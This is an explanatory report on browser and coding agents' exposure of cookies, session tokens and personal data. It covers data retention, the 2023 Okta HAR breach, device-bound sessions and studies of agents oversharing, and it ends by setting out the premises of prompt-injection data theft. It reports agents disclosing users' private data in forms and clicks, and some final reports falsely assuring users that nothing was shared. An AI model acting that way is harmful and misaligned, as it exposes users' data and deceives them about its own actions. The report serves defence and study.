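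A coding agent with a command line can also write a script that controls the browser from outside the page, for example with Puppeteer. Because Puppeteer works through the DevTools Protocol, it can return a page's `HttpOnly` cookies too.

Turning off only the network tools is less useful because of these abilities. Google's server has a setting that removes its two network tools, but its list of settings has no equivalent for the debugging category, which includes the script tool. A "slim" mode leaves only three tools, for navigation, screenshots and running scripts. An agent in this mode could still retrieve the patient's record and her stored token.

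Of the seven products that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested, only Claude for Chrome ran scripts in pages. Zenity Labs compares this ability to cross-site scripting, the attack that `HttpOnly` was meant to limit. The comparison accurately describes what the code can reach, but here the user's agent writes the script instead of an attacker, so harm requires the agent to make a mistake or follow someone else's instructions.

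Anthropic's advice to developers is stricter than its practice in the extension. Anthropic tells developers to enable the script tool "only in sessions that hold no credentials", because the code can use the page's cookies and storage and make same-site requests. But Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* presents the use of existing logins as a main benefit of the extension, and in version 1.0.56 the script tool was available on all normal web pages. The extension has safeguards that an outside developer might lack, including a classifier that reviews actions before Claude takes them.

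### Is a read-only tool a safe tool?

Many people who set up agents separate tools that only read from tools that change something, and let the agent use the read-only ones freely. Glama's *read_page*, an entry in a directory of MCP servers, gives the label "Read-only" to a tool that can return all of a page's elements. PolicyLayer's *read_page*, from a company that sells a gateway for checking agents' tool calls, recommends a rule under which a similar tool "is read-only, so it stays allowed".

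A tool that only reads can't transfer money, delete a file or send a message, so there is nothing to undo if the agent calls it by mistake. In Hossen's experiment, the agent harmed the user by clicking on a consent screen, which an agent with only reading tools could not have done. If such an agent also reports only to the user, a hostile page may distort its answer but has no obvious way to get data out. PolicyLayer's rule comes fairly close to this arrangement because it denies every other tool on the same server.

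But the argument depends on the agent having no other way to act, and few agents are so limited. A coding agent usually has a command line, and may have an email tool from another server. Even opening a web page sends data, because the site's server receives the address and the agent can put text in that address. Once an agent has both a reading tool and some way to send data, tools that are safe on their own may be unsafe together.

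The "read-only" label also describes only what a tool does to the site, not what it returns. Taking a screenshot of a weather page and taking a memory snapshot of a bank's page are both read-only, but if the snapshot contains a bearer token, whoever receives the token may be able to make changes that the tool could not.

Script tools don't fit the division between tools that read and tools that act. Agents often use them just to read a value, but the same tool can run a script that reads a patient's appointment date or one that cancels the appointment. A gateway that checks only the tool's name can't distinguish the two. It would have to examine the code, and it can be hard to tell what code will do before it runs.

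Anthropic's controls focus mainly on actions. In version 1.0.56, reading a page, clicking and typing were separate permissions. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that even on sites where the user always allows actions, Claude asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorization, but it does not list reading. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes a separate check before "anything consequential" and gives submitting a form, sending a message and downloading a file as examples.

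Users who choose manual approval get a request before each action, and Claude asks before it opens a financial site. Anthropic scans what its tools return for planted instructions, but not for tokens or medical notes. Checks on actions can stop the agent from passing on a secret, but they happen after the agent has read it, so they can't keep it out of the agent's context.

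## Where copies of a secret go, and what a copied token is worth

Suppose a developer at the payroll company wants to find out why the payday is blank on an employee's page. She has connected Claude Code to her signed-in browser through Google's Chrome DevTools server, and the agent fetches the details of the failing request, which include her session cookie. Copies of the cookie now collect outside the browser, in some places she can't see or control.

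### From the browser to the model's provider

The cookie first passes through Google's server, a small program on the developer's own computer. Chrome for Developers describes it as a local process that sends no browser data, session tokens or telemetry to Google. But according to Chrome DevTools' README for the server, the performance tools may send the URLs of pages they record to CrUX, a Google service that holds speed measurements from real Chrome users. The server also sends usage statistics to Google by default, such as how often tool calls succeed and how long they take.

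The usage statistics contradict the promise of no telemetry, although Google doesn't mention page content when describing them. The page addresses matter more here because they may contain a password-reset value or a signature. The user can turn off both when starting the server.

Both statements are about what Google's program sends to Google, so we can't tell from them who receives the cookie. The program passes its results to the agent, which sends them to a model that usually runs on the provider's computers. With Claude Code, the cookie normally goes to Anthropic. With Gemini CLI, Google's own coding agent, the cookie would still reach Google as part of the conversation with the model.

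A secret that the agent reads would go to the model repeatedly, because the software resends earlier results at each step. In a 30-step task, a cookie that the agent reads at the third step is sent again at each of the remaining 27 steps, unless the software trims or summarizes the conversation.

Google is more careful with the AI help built into Chrome's developer tools. According to Google's *Data usage and enterprise controls*, when a developer asks about a console message, the model receives the related request's headers without cookies, authentication fields or custom fields, but not the response body.

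### What the provider keeps

How long the provider keeps the cookie depends mainly on the developer's account. The periods below come from Anthropic's *Data usage* (which covers Claude Code), *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, and from OpenAI's guide to data controls for developers.

| How the user reaches the model | How long the provider normally keeps the text | What the user can change |
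|---|---|---|
| Claude conversation on a personal plan | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Delete it at any time |
| Claude Code on a personal plan | 30 days, or 5 years if the user allows training | Turn training off |
| Anthropic's API | Up to 30 days | Ask for zero data retention |
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse; the Responses API also stores responses for at least 30 days by default | Turn off stored responses; apply for zero data retention |

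Anthropic's documents differ slightly on how long the company retains API data. *API and data retention* states that Anthropic doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for certain models. The company's privacy page gives a general retention period of 30 days for inputs and outputs. A developer without a special agreement should probably assume 30 days.

Anthropic may keep the five-year copies for training in "de-identified" form. That may hide whose conversation it was, but removing a name doesn't disable a token in the same record. If the user deletes the conversation, Anthropic won't use it to train future models, but it doesn't remove the data from models it has already trained. Training is unlikely to expose a usable session cookie, since most cookies will have expired before anyone can use the new model. It is a greater risk for information that doesn't expire, such as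 a home address or a diagnosis.

The tool that read the data also affects whether Anthropic can train on it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists data collected by Claude for Chrome as eligible for training if the user allows it. It excludes raw content from MCP servers unless that content is copied directly into the conversation. The same payroll record could therefore be eligible if the extension read it and ineligible if Google's MCP server did.

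Businesses can ask either company for zero data retention, which means the company doesn't store prompts and responses after returning the answer. Anthropic doesn't offer this on personal plans. It also doesn't normally offer it for its Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onward, which require 30 days of retention. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, it may keep the text for up to two years, even for a customer with zero retention.

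OpenAI has tried to avoid a similar requirement. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across several interactions without retaining the customer's data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day rule. However, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after telling them in writing.

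Some of the provider's staff may be able to read what it keeps. According to *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for a product it has since discontinued, a limited number of authorized employees and outside service providers could open a user's conversations and screenshots to investigate abuse, provide support or handle legal matters. They could also do so to improve the models, unless the user had opted out. OpenAI deleted the material within 90 days of the user deleting the chat.

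Screenshots can leave a separate copy of a secret. When Claude in Chrome works without asking for approval at each step, an automated check reviews its actions and can see the latest screenshot. Anthropic says it can keep a copy of that screenshot in its record of the check, but doesn't say for how long. Side panel sessions also go into the user's history, and the user can reopen them on other devices, so a payslip on the screen at work may later appear on a tablet at home.

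OpenAI doesn't keep a separate complete record of what its Codex agent does in Chrome. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, the company stores browser activity only when that activity becomes part of the agent's context, for example as page text, a screenshot or a tool call. Pages the agent never read aren't stored, but the developer's cookie would be, because a tool call returned it.

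Deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily delete the signed-in session used during it. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser, separate from the one on the user's device, that keeps its own cookies and signed-in sessions, which the user has to clear separately. OpenAI has retired its ChatGPT Atlas browser, but *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* warns that deleting ChatGPT chats doesn't delete Atlas cookies or browser memories, and that uninstalling Atlas may not delete them either.

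### The transcript on the user's own computer

Claude Code also writes a transcript to the developer's disk so she can resume the session later. Anthropic warns that anything that passes through a tool, including credentials, goes into this file as plain text. The file is protected only by the operating system's permissions, which keep out other users of the computer but not programs running under the developer's own account. Those programs may include the next agent she starts.

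By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days. The developer can shorten this to one day or stop the program from writing transcripts. But if she started or last continued the session in Claude's desktop app or in Cowork, the transcript normally stays unless she sets a separate limit.

She can also use a single command to delete one project's transcripts, the prompts she typed and the agent's saved notes. The command doesn't remove the agent's temporary working files or memory snapshots of Claude Code itself, which a user can take to investigate a fault in the program. A snapshot contains the full conversation and any credentials the program held, and the automatic cleanup doesn't delete it either.

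If the developer uses Claude through her employer, another copy may exist that she can't delete. Anthropic's Compliance API gives organizations access to records of their members' activity, including transcripts of Claude Code sessions on employees' own machines. It stores those transcripts for six years unless the organization sets a different period. The payroll company might still have the cookie years after the developer cleared her laptop. The cookie would almost certainly be useless by then, but the bank details in the same response might still be correct.

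### Saved files, code, memory and bug reports

A response body that Google's server or Playwright saves to a file doesn't reach the provider unless the agent opens the file. But the file can remain after the conversation ends, even if the developer deletes the transcript. If the agent saves it in the project folder, the developer may later upload it with her code.

The agent might also write the cookie into the code. For example, if the developer asks for a test that repeats the failing request, the agent may copy the whole request into the test, including the cookie. Programmers usually keep code in a version control system, which preserves every earlier version, so colleagues with access to the project can still find the cookie in the history after the developer deletes it.

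Claude Code's automatic memory is a set of notes the agent keeps for later sessions. A note might explain how to start the test server, but the agent could also write down a working token it has found. The 30-day cleanup doesn't delete these notes. When a later session reads them, it sends the token to the provider again, even if the original transcript is gone.

Bug reports can spread a secret further. Claude Code's feedback command sends the full conversation to Anthropic, which keeps it for five years. The user can also choose to create an issue in a public GitHub repository, where anyone could read it. Google's server can write detailed logs to a file, and Chrome DevTools recommends this for bug reports. Developers should check the file for addresses and tokens before attaching it.

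Claude Code filters one type of report, the session transcript it may ask to share with Anthropic after a satisfaction survey. If the user agrees, it removes known patterns of keys and tokens before uploading the transcript, which Anthropic keeps for up to six months. The filter probably works best on keys that start with a recognizable prefix. A session cookie is often a random string, so it may get through, and the filter doesn't remove other private content.

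### The Okta breach of 2023

Support teams asked for recorded browser traffic long before browser agents existed. Okta, which provides login services to other companies, asked customers with technical problems to upload an HTTP Archive (HAR) file. The file records the messages between a browser and a site, so support staff can reproduce what the customer's browser did. Okta (2023) acknowledged that such files can also contain cookies and session tokens that an attacker can use to impersonate the user.

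From September 28 to October 17, 2023, an intruder had access to files in Okta's support system. The files belonged to 134 customers, fewer than 1% of Okta's customers, according to *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, a report by the company's chief security officer (Bradbury, 2023). Some were HAR files containing session tokens, which the intruder used to take over the sessions of five customers. Bradbury doesn't say how many files contained working tokens, so the figures don't show how often a stolen token worked.

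The intruder got in with the password of a service account, an account meant for software rather than a person. An employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop, and the password was saved to that Google account. Okta thinks the password was most likely exposed when someone compromised the employee's personal account or device.

One customer, the password manager company 1Password, reported suspicious activity to Okta on September 29. Okta's investigators didn't notice the downloads for 14 days because they were checking the log entries created when someone opens a file from a support case. The intruder had gone directly to a list of files, which creates a different entry. On October 13 another customer, BeyondTrust, gave Okta an IP address the intruder had used, which led Okta to the compromised account.

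On October 17, Okta revoked the tokens in the HAR files it knew about. On October 19, it revoked those in a further set of files, including some it had missed because logs arrived late. Revoking a token made every copy useless at once, wherever the intruder had stored it. Okta could do this because it had issued the tokens. If a customer's recording had also captured a token from another company's site, Okta couldn't have revoked that one.

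Afterwards, Okta disabled the service account, blocked personal Google profiles in Chrome on its laptops and added monitoring to the support system. It also began tying administrators' sessions to their network, so they have to log in again when the network changes. Bradbury later announced in *October Customer Support Security Incident* that administrators' sessions would by default end after 12 hours, or after 15 minutes without activity. In the same update, he disclosed that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of all users of the affected support system.

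An agent's transcript can contain the same material as those HAR files if its tools return full headers. Okta's customers had to record and upload their traffic deliberately, but Claude Code writes its transcript automatically, and the developer might not think of it as a recording of her browser.

### What decides a copied token's value

A token's lifetime determines which of these copies matter. Google's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* gives an example of an ordinary login cookie that lasts 30 days, about as long as the developer's transcript. Anyone who found the transcript in its first weeks could probably use the cookie. A bearer token that expires after an hour would be useless to most people who find it later, unless the same response contained a refresh token.

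A cookie's expiry date determines when the browser deletes it, but a thief can keep a copy indefinitely, so the server has to enforce its own limit. An inactivity limit, such as Okta's 15 minutes, works well against someone who finds an old transcript. It works less well while the user is still active in the same session, because her requests may also keep the session alive for the thief.

The value of a copied token also depends on its permissions. A token that can only read a public calendar is worth little, while the session cookie of an Okta administrator may give access to a whole company's systems. Session cookies usually carry all of the user's rights on a site, but a site can limit a bearer token, for example to reading one kind of record. Two-step login doesn't reduce the value of either once someone has copied it. Google points out in *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions*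 that the theft happens after login, when the user has already passed the second step.

A user who learns that a token has leaked should normally revoke it before trying to delete the copies. Logging out usually does this, because a well-built site then deletes its record of the session. Closing the tab or clearing the browser's cookies doesn't, because the server still accepts the token. Some sites use self-contained tokens, which the server checks by their signature instead of looking up a record, and these may keep working after logout until they expire. Revocation also doesn't protect other private data in the transcript, such as the employee's bank account number.

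A site can also bind a token to something the thief doesn't have. Okta's network check requires administrators to log in again if their session appears on a network with a different operator. An intruder in another country would normally fail this check, but one who used the same internet provider as the administrator might pass it.

### Device Bound Session Credentials

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) ties a session to the computer on which the user logged in. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) explain why Google's engineers turned to hardware. Capable malware running on a computer can read the files and memory where the browser keeps its cookies, and they think software alone cannot reliably prevent this. DBSC instead makes a copied cookie expire quickly and impossible to renew on another computer.

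It relies on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key can produce signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them but can't forge them. The exchange works as follows:

1. The user logs in, and the site's response asks the browser to start a bound session.
2. The browser creates a key pair in the computer's security chip and sends the site the public key, with a signature as proof that it holds the private one. The private key never leaves the chip.
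3. The site sends back a cookie with a short life. Report URI, a web security service that uses DBSC, sets it to five minutes.
4. Before the cookie expires, or when a request needs a new one, the browser contacts the site again and signs a fresh challenge. The site checks the signature against the public key and issues the next cookie.

If the payroll site used this system with a five-minute cookie, someone who found the cookie in the developer's transcript a week later couldn't use it, or renew it without the security chip in the developer's computer. A recorded signature shouldn't help either, because it answers a challenge that the site has already used. The system would probably also have made most of the cookies in Okta's HAR files useless before the intruder opened them. Okta has since taken part in Google's trials of the system.

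Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions but give no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Delitz (2025) notes in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained* that a thief can still use a stolen cookie until it expires. In this example that is up to five minutes, which may be enough for an automated attack.

W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (DBSC, 2025), protects only the cookies that a site binds with it. A bearer token in local storage, a refresh token in a response body or a signed link would still work elsewhere unless the site protected it in some other way. If the site still accepts its old long-lived cookie alone, a thief could use that instead.

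Many sessions aren't yet protected by Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC). Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* announced the feature for Chrome 145. It became the default for Google Workspace users in Chrome on Windows from May 28, 2026, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Helme's *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* reported that the Mac version was arriving gradually and that his own browser was in a comparison group without it. Delitz listed support in Microsoft Edge as of October 2026, but no announced plans for Safari and a negative position from Mozilla, which makes Firefox.

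Each site also has to build its side of the exchange. If either side lacks support, the login continues with an ordinary cookie, and the user may not notice the difference. TechSpot reports that the Application tab of Chrome's developer tools shows when a session is bound.

Binding doesn't stop anyone who works through the user's own browser. Chrome attaches a bound cookie to requests that the agent triggers, as it does with an `HttpOnly` cookie, and renews the bound cookie when necessary. The requests come from the computer the cookie is bound to, even if a planted instruction prompted them or another program has taken over the running browser.

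The draft standard states that DBSC does not aim to prevent temporary access to a session while the attacker is on the user's device. Any program running as the user can probably still get the chip to sign, even though it can't extract the key. An attacker who already controls the browser when the user logs in can also bind the session to his own key and continue it from his own computer.

W3C's editors expect some benefit even against an attacker on the device, since malware that has to act locally is easier to detect. That argument is weaker for a browser agent, because the user has let it click, type and send requests in her session, and a harmful request may look much like the work she asked for.

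## Disclosure without planted instructions: when the agent shares what it has read

Binding a cookie to one computer keeps a thief from using it on another, but an agent can still give away private data by typing it into a website's form, even when no attacker has planted instructions on the page.

The shopper from the first section asks an agent to return a purchase and gives it the item, the date and the reason. Those three facts are the authorized data, meaning what the user gives the agent for the task plus any sources she tells it to use. The reachable data is everything the agent could open or read while it works, which here includes the order history, address book and billing records in her shop account. She could open the same pages if she filled in the form herself, but she would probably notice that the shop doesn't need her sister's phone number to process the return.

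### How an empty field leads to disclosure

Cheong and colleagues built their GapLeak experiment around forms with one field that the authorized data couldn't fill. They describe three stages:

1. **Source escalation.** The form asks for an order number that the user didn't supply. The agent could leave the field blank or ask her, but it opens her order history instead.
2. **Context accumulation.** The pages it opens also show other purchases, addresses and billing details. All of this stays in the agent's context for the rest of the task.
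3. **Guidance-amplified disclosure.** The form has optional fields, with notes explaining how extra detail could help. The agent fills them in from its context.

The notes are ordinary visible text and contain no instructions to open other sources or change the agent's task. The experiment therefore differs from attacks that use planted instructions, although a simulated adversary still wrote the notes.

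| Task | What the agent could reach beyond the user's summary | Extra detail the form invited |
|---|---|---|
| Job application | Full work history, references, notes on client projects | Another contact in case interview times change |
| Product return | Order history, address book, billing details, support messages | A saved household contact |
| Travel booking | Past trips, family contacts, loyalty numbers, payment records | An invoice or card note |
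| Medical intake | Insurance records, medical history, medication list, family contacts | Details of insurance coverage |

The researchers ran these tasks on three agent frameworks, the programs that connect a model to a browser. BrowserUse is an open-source desktop program, DoBrowser is a commercial Chrome extension, and Agent-E is an open-source agent that adds an overlay to the page. The six main models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4. Not every model worked in every framework, and DoBrowser used Gemini 3 Flash in place of two older Gemini models, which left 16 combinations. Each combination attempted each task 10 times, for 640 runs per version of the experiment. All the websites ran locally and contained data about invented people.

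### What the 37% measures

The headline figure of about 37% combines two scores for completed forms and is not the share of runs in which an agent disclosed something. The first score covers the user's own data and averaged 36.2%. The second is the share of a fixed list of other people's details that appeared in the form, and it averaged 38.6%.

The score for the user's own data is itself an average of breadth and severity. The product return form has five categories of sensitive data, with weights that add up to 16. If an agent submits only billing details, which have a weight of 5, the breadth is 1/5, or 20%, and the severity is 5/16, or about 31%. The form therefore scores about 26%.

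The share of completed forms with any disclosure outside the researchers' limits was much higher, at about three-quarters. Agents completed the task in 41.1% of the 640 runs, but did so without unauthorized disclosure in only 10.3% of all runs.

To test the effect of the missing field, the researchers added it to the user's summary and left the form's notes in place. Completion rose to 59.1% and completion without disclosure to 31.1%, so just under half of the completed forms still disclosed something. According to the paper's abstract, adding the field reduced disclosure by more than 50%. According to its introduction, disclosure rises by more than 50% when the field is missing, which would mean that adding it reduces disclosure by more than a third. The field clearly matters, but the size of its effect depends on the measure.

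The effect also varied between tasks. In the job application, the missing field was an email address, and three models invented a plausible one in every run. They disclosed nothing sensitive, but the researchers counted these runs as failures because the address didn't match the correct one. In the travel booking, several models disclosed more when the summary was complete. They followed the notes and filled in the optional fields, which they had left blank when the summary was missing a field.

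When the summary was complete and the form had neutral wording, agents completed 83.3% of runs with no unauthorized disclosure. But neutral wording alone did not prevent disclosure. When agents had the user's full records instead of a summary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered 82% of the listed details about other people in the neutrally worded travel form.

Not all of this was clearly "unauthorized." The prompts told the agent to "start with" the summary and gave the address of the folder or account that held the rest, which a human assistant might well take as permission to look further. The researchers also counted every optional field as unauthorized. On the neutral medical form, most models scored 100% for other people's details because they filled in the family contact, which many patients would want to provide.

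### Telling the agent to use only authorized sources

An obvious remedy is to tell the agent what it may use. Cheong and colleagues tried two versions of this. In the mild version, they told the agent that the summary should normally be enough. In the strict version, they listed the permitted sources and fields and told the agent to leave anything else blank.

| Instruction to the agent | Runs completed | Completed with no unauthorized disclosure |
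|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 10.3% |
| Mild guidance | 38.3% | 20.8% |
| Strict rules | 29.8% | 23.3% |

Under the strict rules, the agent still disclosed something in about 22% of completed forms. The paper's introduction gives 77%, but that figure seems to be the share of all runs that did not end in a clean success, including those that failed for other reasons. It is also uncertain how much the rules lower the completion rate, because the paper gives the rate without instructions as 41.1% in one place and 52.8% in another.

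The strict rules worked best where the sensitive fields were clearly separate from the required ones. On the medical form, agents using BrowserUse stopped disclosing sensitive data altogether. In the travel booking, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 withheld so much that they entered placeholders such as "N/A" even in required fields, and the researchers counted those runs as failures too.

Even on the medical form, the agents still opened the sensitive records. They kept the contents out of the form, but the records had already entered the context and gone to the model's provider. The rules therefore reduced disclosure much more than exposure.

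### Checking the form before the agent submits it

The researchers' own remedy acts only when the agent tries to submit a form. A second model, GPT-5.5, then compares each field with the user's summary and clears any optional field whose content it can't derive from that summary.

They tested this check on BrowserUse with three models and all four tasks, running each combination 10 times, for a total of 120 runs. The average score for the user's own data fell from 32.4% to 1.2%, and the score for other people's details fell from 43.9% to 1.4%. The completion rate stayed at 65% because the check never changes a required field.

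The check needs three pieces of information:

- **What the user authorized.** In the experiment this was a written summary. A user who types "return the kettle" hasn't written one, so the software would have to work out what she meant to share.
- **Which fields the form requires.** The researchers supplied this list in advance. They suggest reading it from the page in real use.
- **Everything the agent is about to send.** The check has to sit between the agent and the website and read the completed form.

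The list of required fields is the weakest of the three. The check always lets these fields through, along with any private data in them. For example, GPT 5.4 answered a required field about professional experience with an employer's name and a job title that weren't in the summary. If the software reads the list from the page, a dishonest website could also get around the check by marking "backup contact" as required. The experiment didn't test this, because both versions of each form had the same required fields.

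The second model also receives the private data it removes. If it comes from a different company than the agent's model, one more provider now has the shopper's billing details. Asking the shopper to approve the form instead would avoid that extra copy. But Cheong and colleagues point out that the form would already seem complete to her, and that the agent would already have read the sensitive sources.

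### How a choice can reveal a fact the agent never types

A check on form fields can't catch disclosure through clicks. Suppose a user asks an agent to look up her subscription plan on one site and then find a help page on another. The second site has a guide for each plan and a general help page. If the agent opens the Premium guide, the site logs the request, and its operator can infer that she has the Premium plan even though the agent hasn't typed anything about her.

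*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 scenarios, each about one kind of secret, such as an occupation, a bank or a recent bereavement. Each scenario had five versions of the first task, and six models ran the resulting 100 tasks in BrowserUse. The user's instructions always included "Don't tell any website about my other accounts or my personal details." The second site always offered a general option that completed the task without revealing anything.

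The study covers 9,760 sessions, and in 7,630 of them the agent had learned a secret on the first site. In those sessions, it chose the option matching the secret 4,663 times (61.1%) and the general option 31.2% of the time.

A matching choice reveals something only if it depends on what the agent knows. If agents always opened the Premium guide, the operator would learn nothing from the request. The researchers therefore ran several controls:

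- In some sessions the agent skipped the first site and did only the second task. It then chose the general option 87.2% of the time.
- The researchers gave the user each possible secret in turn. Agents picked a given option in 61.1% of sessions when it matched the secret, but in only 1.2% when the user had a different one.
- They shuffled the options for every session. An agent that always picked the same position would have matched the secret about 17.9% of the time.
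- They replaced names in the first site's addresses with meaningless codes, so the agent had to read the page to learn the secret.

Together these controls make it very likely that the secret caused the choice. The researchers also subtracted the rate at which agents chose the same option without knowing the secret to get their main score. Each model's average score was still between 53.4 and 65.7 percentage points.

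Many agents disclosed secrets they had already identified as private. In 1,383 sessions, the agent's notes after the first task stated that it would not share what it had learned, but it revealed the secret in 784 of them (56.7%). Users would often not find out, because in 34.5% of the 4,663 leaking sessions the final report assured them that the agent had disclosed no personal or account information. In one of these sessions, Claude opened the Premium guide and then said it had used the plan name only "internally" to pick the guide. Users should therefore check such assurances against a record of the agent's actions.

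The wording of the second task probably raised the leak rate. It often asked for the page or route that "applies to" the user, or for the resources "most relevant" to her. An agent that chose the general option would do that part of the task less well, so its instructions conflicted. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because two scenarios about linking outside accounts also used "applies" and averaged only 8.6 and 10.0 points.

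Agents were much better at hiding which companies the user had accounts with than at hiding personal attributes, account settings or links to particular documents. The score for revealing the user's bank was 2.6 points, while scores for the other categories ranged from 72.8 to 95.6. Agents may treat naming a bank as sharing account information, but picking a help page as only using it.

### Agents on the market and real shops

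Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, tested eight agents that were already available. They asked each one to find the cheapest shoes on a test site, which linked to a page on another domain with a form for personal details. One version of the page offered a discount for filling in the form, and the other hid the price until the agent filled it in. The researchers invented a user called Sarah and put facts about her in different places, such as an earlier chat message, a connected Gmail account or the browser's saved addresses and passwords.

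Three agents disclosed facts from the earlier chat. Claude for Chrome gave only Sarah's age and zip code, and only when the page hid the price. Claude Computer Use, Anthropic's tool for controlling a whole desktop, and Director, a service that runs a browser in the cloud, also disclosed her login details, sexual orientation and race. Director also disclosed her credit card number. A fourth agent, ChatGPT Agent, once worked out the zip code from the IP address and submitted it.

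The other four disclosed nothing about Sarah. They typically entered a placeholder such as "test@example.com" or reported that they couldn't find the price. This is weak evidence of caution for two of them, Amazon's Nova Act and Browser Use (written "BrowserUse" in the other studies). Neither had a memory or a connected account, so they had no facts about her to disclose in these tests.

No agent disclosed the address or password saved in the browser, and none appears to have searched the connected Gmail account for Sarah's details. In GapLeak, by contrast, the prompt included the location of the user's records. These results suggest that agents more readily share information that is already in their context, or that the user has pointed them to, than information they would have to look for unprompted.

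In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) ran 1,080 shopping sessions on the real Amazon and eBay sites, using two frameworks and three older OpenAI models. Each prompt mixed facts the task needed with facts it didn't. In one prompt, a user looking for diabetes test strips also mentioned her divorce, her budget and her taste for premium brands.

The paper reports that agents revealed irrelevant facts five times as often through actions, such as clicking a filter, as through typed text. That ratio comes from one setup, GPT-4o in Browser Use on Amazon, where 905 actions and 182 text entries revealed such facts. With the same model and framework on eBay, the counts were 28 actions and 58 text entries. Actions outnumbered text entries in 11 of the 12 combinations of shop, framework and model, but the ratio ranged from less than two to more than 50. The evidence that agents reveal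 more through actions than through text is therefore stronger than the evidence for a factor of five.

Many of these events were also fairly harmless. The researchers counted a click on a Bluetooth filter as oversharing even though the user had written that she wanted Bluetooth, because the task didn't strictly need it. In the searches they compared, the models left out irrelevant health information but included lifestyle preferences.

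In a small test with 13 invented users, telling the agent not to use irrelevant information raised the oversharing rate from 58.9% to 86.0%. Roh and colleagues suspect that the warning drew the model's attention to the facts it should have ignored. Removing those facts from the prompt worked better, and in Browser Use it also raised the share of completed tasks from 73.4% to 99.4%. However, this method requires someone to decide in advance which facts the task needs.

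The same researchers tried ten prompts on three commercial products. Perplexity's Comet pasted a whole forwarded email, including a history of childhood abuse, into the search box of a site that lists therapists. They detected no oversharing by ChatGPT Atlas or Brave's agent. Two of the four researchers work for Brave, and they inspected the sessions by hand, so the favorable result for Brave needs independent confirmation.

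### Artificial sites and older models

Agents overshare on real websites as well as imitation ones. Roh and colleagues found oversharing in every setup on two real shops, and Comet disclosed the abuse history on a real website. The percentages from GapLeak and AgentTell may partly reflect their artificial pages, so they may not apply to ordinary browsing. Both used simple imitations of websites, and AgentTell's always offered neatly matched options that few real sites would.

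The age of the models explains less. AgentTell included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which are newer than any model that carried out the tasks in GapLeak. GPT-5.6 had the highest leak rate of the six, at 69.9%. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 leading agents on tasks across email, calendars and to-do lists. Twelve of them leaked in more than half of the scenarios, and the average was 67.9%. The slips it measured included adding a private item that was next to the right one on the screen and sending suitable content to the wrong person.

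Greater ability can increase disclosure, because an agent that fails before it reaches the form can't submit anything. With the full records and the manipulative version of the product return, Sonnet 4.6 completed every run and scored 91.9% for the user's own data, while Gemini 2.5 Pro completed two of ten runs and scored zero. Agent-E's low scores in GapLeak have a similar explanation, since it completed only 10% to 20% of its runs, depending on the task. None of these studies covers the stronger models released since, and better training could change the pattern, but the results give no reason to expect that ability alone will fix the problem.

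### Live accounts and network reading

None of the main experiments gave an agent a real person's signed-in account. GapLeak used copies of account pages, AgentTell started every session with an empty browser profile, and the agents tested by Roh and colleagues revealed facts from their prompts. These experiments show what agents do with private data once they have it, but they don't measure how often an agent will disclose something from a user's own bank or email account. A real account also holds far more than an invented one, and its owner may not remember everything in it.

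The experiments didn't test network reading either. Their agents worked from screenshots, page elements and text, and in GapLeak they had to open a separate page to reach each sensitive source. An agent that reads response bodies could skip that step. On the payroll site, for example, a single response would put the employee's home address in the agent's context. If a form on another site later had an address field, the agent would already have an address to enter.

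In AgentTell, the average score was 70.7 points when the first task required the secret and 32.0 when the secret was merely on the same page. Most of the difference came from how often agents wrote the secret in their notes, which they did in 93.3% of sessions in the first case and 25.5% in the second. Once they had written it down, they revealed it about equally often in both cases. Extra fields in a response body resemble the second case, so an agent would probably disclose them less often than data it had used, but still often enough to be a concern.

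Forms rarely have a field for a session token, and no option on a page corresponds to one, so an agent is less likely to disclose a token in these ways than a home address. The nearest evidence comes from Ukani and colleagues. When their test page prompted Director for a username and password, it supplied both to a domain that Sarah had never mentioned. A support form with a field for "the full request, including headers" might collect a token in the same way, but none of these studies tested this.

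The GapLeak check should work equally well on data from network traffic, because it compares the form with the user's summary regardless of where the agent found each value. It wouldn't cover a search query, a click or a web address that the agent composes itself. Protecting those routes requires rules on where data may flow.

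## Theft through instructions planted in web content

In the oversharing experiments, nobody told the agents to reveal private data. An attacker can do so by putting instructions in text that an agent will read. If the agent obeys, it may open the user's accounts, collect data from them and send it to the attacker, while the user thinks the agent is summarizing a web page.

### Four premises

Stealing data this way depends on four premises:

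1. The agent reads text that an outsider could have written.
2. The agent may treat some of that text as an instruction.
3. The agent can read the user's private data.
4. The agent can send data somewhere the outsider can see it.

If all four premises are true, an outsider can plant an instruction to fetch private data and send it out, and the agent will sometimes follow it. How often it does so depends mostly on how well the model resists such instructions. The other three premises depend on the agent's setup.

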